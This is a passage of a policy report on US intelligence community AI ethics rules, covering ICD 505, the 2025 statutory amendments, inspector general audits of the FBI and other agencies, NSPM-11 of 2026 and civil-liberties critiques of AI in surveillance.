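Under the original ICD 505, the IC's diversity office helped to address unintended bias and was responsible for ensuring compliance with non-discrimination and accessibility laws. ODNI removed the office from the directive in a technical amendment in 2025, citing three executive orders that President Trump signed on 20 January. The amendment kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the bias duties of the Chief AI Officer, the chief data officer and the Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. The agencies' legal obligations did not change,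 but the directive no longer gave any one office the specific job of checking AI against non-discrimination law.

ICD 505 itself did not provide much of what Congress had asked for in 2023. Elements may decide how often to test for shifts in performance, and the chief data officer still had to write the standards for documenting synthetic data, which Congress had wanted in place by December 2024.

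### The amendments of December 2025

Congress legislated on the subject again in the defence act of 18 December 2025. The U.S. Code now requires each IC element to have a Chief AI Officer, replacing the vaguer title of "lead" from 2022. The IC's Chief AI Officer, or another officer the DNI designates, must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards include benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and recognising objects in images, and must cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance.

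A shared benchmark fills one of the larger gaps in the 2020 text, in which ODNI left each team to choose its own required level of performance. An overseer could use it to compare two agencies' translation tools, or to ask why one bought the worse product. Congress also told agency heads to track the same qualities in the AI they already use, and asked for secure facilities where agencies can test a model before acquiring it.

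The amendments apply the DNI's policies, "to the greatest extent possible", to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. Congress added that none of the new testing provisions allows intelligence officials to direct a supplier to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The amendments left the reference to the Principles and the Ethics Framework unchanged.

### What inspectors general found

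Little is public about how agencies have used the ethics guidance. The best evidence comes from three inspector general reports under the 2022 act, which cover four of the 18 IC elements. No comparable evidence is public for the CIA, the NSA or the NGA. The auditors did their work before Haines signed ICD 505, when the guidance did not yet bind the agencies directly.

A common complaint was that agencies were waiting for the DNI. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the Energy Department's intelligence office had met only one of the 13 requirements auditors identified and could not meet 11 of the others until the DNI acted. The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI, and its Chief AI Officer was delaying an internal policy until the DNI issued guidance under section 6702. Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence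 Capabilities* (2025) concluded that without that guidance, the office could not ensure that its future AI work would be consistent with the Principles. The office could have based a policy on the two 2020 documents, which had been on ODNI's website for four years by then, but it seems not to have considered them a substitute for instructions.

The FBI set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021, a year before Congress acted, to check proposed uses of AI against the Principles, the Ethics Framework and other federal rules. A team submits a form on the purpose, benefits, risks and privacy implications of its project and then meets the council, which decides by majority vote. If the team can't show that it meets the requirements, it must revise its plan or drop the project. This is the clearest public example of an agency turning the Framework's 2020 questions into a procedure that can change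 or stop a project.

The procedure then stalled. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives these figures for January 2022 to July 2024:

| | Uses | Average time | Longest wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 20 | 40 days | not given |
| Still pending in July 2024 | 17 | 173 days | 302 days |

The council approved only one use in the first seven months of 2024. The FBI had paused all but urgent reviews that year because new White House rules were arriving and it expected NSM-25 to change the requirements again. DOJ OIG blamed the changing rules for much of the delay, which is probably right. The 40-day average understates how long the council took because it excludes unfinished cases.

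A more serious problem was that the council originally exempted AI on national security systems, where the FBI does its intelligence work. FBI officials told the auditors that the 2022 act applied only to AI on those systems. So for its first few years, the council applied the intelligence community's ethics guidance mainly to uses outside intelligence, and its 20 approvals are weak evidence about the FBI's intelligence work. The FBI ended the exemption in anticipation of NSM-25.

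FBI staff also said that suppliers can build AI into ordinary software without disclosing it. Few suppliers provide a full list of a product's components, and the bureau can't put a tool through an ethics review if it doesn't know the tool contains AI.

The auditors credited the FBI with "important initial steps" but said they could not fully judge its consistency with the ethics guidance because its AI policy was not yet final. The fourth element, the Drug Enforcement Administration's small intelligence office, had one AI tool, built and vetted by another intelligence agency, that summarised foreign reporting on drugs. The DEA's draft guidelines used the Principles and the Ethics Framework, where applicable, as criteria for approving AI.

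DOJ OIG expected the FBI's backlog to keep growing once reviews resumed in January 2025. The Justice Department's public inventory for 2025 lists 50 FBI uses of AI, more than double the previous number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. The council approved fewer than ten uses a year in 2022 and 2023, and at that pace it would need about five years to approve 50.

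## The 2026 change of national security AI policy and what remains

The FBI's ethics council paused most of its reviews in 2024 to wait for NSM-25. On 5 June 2026, about 19 months after Biden issued that memorandum, President Trump rescinded it and signed NSPM-11 in its place. The new memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Intelligence Community, the Pentagon and other agencies with a national security role. It doesn't mention the Principles or the Ethics Framework.

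### What NSPM-11 requires

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set out four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should start from commercial or open-source products, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.
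- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test it, and must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system their people depend on without the government's approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. It is ethically neutral, since a system can be steered toward bad objectives as easily as good ones. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". It is close to the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, which had no equivalent among the IC's six principles.

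How much the standard adds depends on what counts as corrective action. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz separately assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, took the standard to mean that an agency can cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong. But the definition would also fit an agency that only adjusted the system's settings.

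The rule against changes by suppliers came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. As Nguyen recounts, Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court. The rule may incidentally help with the Ethics Framework's questions about versions, because an agency that has to approve every material change can more easily record which model was running on a given day. The rule also prevents a supplier that discovers misuse from switching the product off.

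In NSPM-11, Trump told the DNI and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that still needs such a company can keep it under a waiver of up to a year, which the agency's head must report to the White House within 30 days. Under the 2024 rules, agencies instead needed waivers to skip safeguards, and had three days to report them.

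At every level, "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain responsible for meeting these obligations. This is compatible with the Ethics Framework's idea of an accountable human, but less demanding. The head of an agency can answer for a system without knowing anything about it, whereas in 2020 ODNI asked what the responsible person must know to judge whether the system is reliable. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that Trump did not say how much human involvement an agency's use of AI requires.

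The language on bias is also narrower. A tool that wrongly flags speakers of one dialect far more often than other speakers has an undesired bias in ODNI's sense, but probably not an ideological bias.

### Unfinished rules

Trump left most of the detail to later documents. A policy for governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems. He told them to make the policy match OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 as far as appropriate. That memorandum requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The new policy could therefore bring back some of the mandatory practices that NSPM-11 removed.

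No public version of the policy appears to exist as of early December. It may be late, or officials may have decided not to release it. The committee itself was in transition. Trump re-established it on 12 June in a separate memorandum, NSPM-12, a week after giving it this task (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

Officials also had until 3 October to produce a joint strategy for AI risk management and standard methods for testing AI. It is unclear whether they met that deadline, because they had to send both documents to the White House for review before any publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified. Either way, the risk strategy would not fully replace the 2024 rules, because Trump asked for "baseline AI security practices" to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. An agency could follow all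 of those practices and still use a secure system to monitor people it should not.

In March 2026, ODNI was already developing its own policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tools across the IC, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*. There is no public sign that ODNI has finished the framework.

The DNI has also changed. Tulsi Gabbard held the post in March, and Jay Clayton held it by October, when the White House gave him a second job. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Clayton would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Congress told the DNI to write the IC's AI policies, and Clayton is now also leading discussions of domestic technology and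 economic policy. His second job might give the IC's rules more weight in the White House or leave him less time for them.

### What is still in force

Nobody in government has publicly explained how NSPM-11 affects the older texts, so the statuses below are inferences from the wording, except those of the statute and NSM-25.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| NSM-25 | Rescinded |
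| 2024 Governance Framework | Almost certainly rescinded with it |
| Section 6702, which names the 2020 documents | In force |
| ICD 505's duty to follow the ethics guidance | Probably in force |
| ICD 505's impact assessments and risk rules | Unclear |
| Principles and Ethics Framework | Probably in force, with no known successor |

A president can't repeal a statute by memorandum, and Trump directed agencies to carry out NSPM-11 "consistent with applicable law". The U.S. Code therefore still requires the DNI's AI policies to follow ODNI's ethics guidance. But Clayton could use the clause on successor guidance to replace the 2020 documents with, say, a single page that repeats NSPM-11's accountability clause.

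Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. The phrase most likely covers the 2024 Governance Framework, because Biden ordered it in NSM-25. It might also cover the interim guidance on foundation models, which ODNI released the following month. It is much less likely to cover the Principles and the Ethics Framework, which ODNI published four years before NSM-25, during Trump's first term.

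The ethics requirement in ICD 505 also has a separate legal basis. Haines issued the directive under the National Security Act, section 6702 and Executive Order 12333, and its sentence about ethics guidance doesn't refer to NSM-25. The directive's rules on impact assessments and risk do refer to NSM-25, and they take their prohibitions and minimum practices from the 2024 Governance Framework.

One reading is that those references no longer point to any rules in force, so an agency must still assess its AI but has no standard to assess it against. The other is that Haines adopted the 2024 rules as the IC's own policy, which would last until a DNI changes it. The second reading has some support in NSPM-11, where Trump told agencies to update their policies only after the new guidance came out, which suggests that he expected the existing policies to operate in the meantime. Still, a lawyer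 would struggle to defend a prohibition that the president has rescinded, and the first reading is probably closer to how agencies will behave.

ODNI does not appear to have revised ICD 505 since the technical amendment of 2025. It still listed the directive in July 2026. An independent list kept by the Federation of American Scientists gave the original date of January 2025, but this is weak evidence because the entry also omits the technical amendment. If the governance policy has not come out, the period for updating ICD 505 has arguably not begun.

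An agency might now want the hypothetical tool that screens a million messages to put the sender of every flagged message on a watch list automatically. In 2025 the tool would probably have counted as high-impact, and the agency would have needed a written waiver to skip any of the 2024 safeguards. Today its staff should still work through the Ethics Framework under ICD 505 and discover that 99% of the flags are wrong. No published rule about AI clearly bars the project at that point, though Executive Order 12333 or the Constitution might.

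Some of the lost prohibitions had no close substitute. NSPM-11 does not ban inferring a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also does not require a warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI output. That requirement was about to matter more, as Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Ethics Framework's question about marking AI output and the general standards of ICD 203 remain.

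### A new name and the promises of 2020

In April 2026 the Ethics Framework was still at version 1.0, almost six years after ODNI called it a living document. The IC's website listed the Framework and the Principles under "AI Ethics" in July, but by November it listed them under "SI Ethics" and their titles included "Super Intelligence".

The change followed an executive order of 29 September, which the White House unveiled together with an agreement with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so its use does not mean that ODNI has written ethics rules for machines that surpass humans. ODNI has announced no new version, so probably only the name has changed.

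The November listing also includes the 2024 Governance Framework, now with "SI" in its title. Someone at ODNI had thus renamed a document that the president had apparently rescinded more than three months before the order on terminology. The listing is therefore not evidence that the 2024 rules still apply, and the presence of the Principles on that page is little evidence of whether anyone at ODNI is maintaining them.

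The further versions and public use cases that Huebner spoke of in 2020 do not seem to have appeared. The page lists no worked example of an agency applying the questions to a real system. Officials such as Ellis talk about their use of AI, but they describe what a tool will do for the agency and rarely explain how anyone judged it fit for use.

The lack of a second version matters more each year because ODNI wrote the questions before chatbots were in wide use, for systems that mostly classified, counted or transcribed. Ellis said that the CIA planned to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, with humans still involved, and that officers would eventually run teams of AI agents. An agent may search several databases and pass its results to another agent before a human sees anything. ODNI's questions about who is accountable at each stage still make sense, but ODNI did not define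 what counts as a stage when a task passes through a dozen agents in a minute.

### The case for speed

*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet released with NSPM-11, says that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and presents accountability as central to the policy. On this view, agencies can move quickly because identifiable leaders will answer for the results.

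CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who had approved the Principles as DNI in 2020, made the practical argument on 30 June in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). He said that the CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to complete a security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to finish most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in the six months before the speech. "We're going to take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go," he said, adding that a risk-free approach doesn't exist. He also said that only people can decide which path to follow.

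The delays Ratcliffe described came from procurement and security checks, and he gave no example of an ethics rule delaying a useful tool. The backlog at the FBI's ethics council supports his case better, but the White House caused much of it by changing the rules. Trump has now changed them again without publishing the replacement, and an agency that waits for the final text could develop a similar backlog.

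Course correction also depends on noticing mistakes. An analyst may well notice when a translation program garbles a sentence. But if a program wrongly marks someone as a threat, the analyst may never learn of the error, because that person usually can't find out and complain. Ratcliffe's approach therefore suits translation better than judgements about individuals, which is roughly the distinction the 2024 rules drew with their high-impact category.

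### The civil liberties objections

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contrasts NSPM-11 with the detailed rules of 2024 and objects that the White House removed the specific safeguards and kept the general promises. EPIC is right about the published text, though the missing governance policy could restore some of the detail.

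EPIC also criticised the phrase "American citizens" in the accountability clause, because the law protects all U.S. persons. The memorandum's loose wording does not remove permanent residents' protection under Executive Order 12333, but agencies may copy the phrase when they rewrite their own policies, and staff may then apply the narrower term.

Others saw NSPM-11 as a move towards caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, pointed to its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance, and contrasted them with the administration's hands-off approach of 2025. EPIC compared the memorandum with Biden's rules, so both assessments can be right. Trump's policy became more restrictive than in 2025 but remained much less specific than the Biden rules he rescinded.

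In Nguyen and Horowitz, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" in the policy, since experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. He doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it, because accountability only works if those who enforce it respect institutional checks. His argument for continuity is more convincing for weapons than for intelligence, because he doesn't discuss the 2024 prohibitions on profiling and tracking people, which were a large part of what Biden's rules added for intelligence agencies.

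Nguyen was more favourable and argued that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. But he thought it had left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He wanted Congress to write the surveillance ban and the accountability rules into law and to fund independent evaluation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

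### Language models and warrantless surveillance

Restoring the 2024 rules would not address the most detailed objection. Faiza Patel argued in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, July 2026) that large language models weaken the older privacy rules that everything else depends on. She focuses on data that agencies collect without a warrant under Executive Order 12333 and Section 702, a law that lets the NSA target foreigners abroad. The NSA had almost 350,000 such targets in 2025, and it also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them.

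Patel examined three protections:

- Retention: a senior official can extend the usual five-year limit on unreviewed information about Americans by finding in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft such findings by the thousand, and an official who signs them in bulk is hardly checking them.
- Masking: reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader must file a request to learn the name. A model given enough reports might work out who it is, with no request and no obvious record.
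- Searching: under Section 702, special limits apply when an analyst enters an American's name, email address or other identifier. A model searches by meaning, so a question about who is organising a protest could bring up an American whom nobody had named.

The argument about searching is the strongest because it concerns what triggers the rule. ODNI's interim guidance relies on each agency's existing procedures, which may depend on someone typing an identifier, and nobody types one when a model retrieves the documents. An agency could treat a model's retrieval with the same care as a typed search, as Huebner wanted in 2019, by logging every document the model opens and counting the retrieval of an American's messages as a search for that person. This would require a new rule but only ordinary technology.

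Patel also doubted that testing could show whether a model is good at predicting who is dangerous. If the model flags a man who never attacks anyone, the flag may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. This is a serious problem for the Ethics Framework's questions about accuracy, because there may be no reliable figure to record for some of the most sensitive uses.

Patel's evidence concerns how language models could weaken these rules more than how agencies have used the models. The government discloses little about its use of language models on intercepted data, so outsiders can't tell to what extent these problems have already occurred. Patel wants Congress to require agencies to disclose how the models perform and to show that the limits on retention, masking and searching still work when analysts use the models.

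Congress could attach rules for language models to the bill that renews Section 702. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, but surveillance can continue under court certifications until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*.
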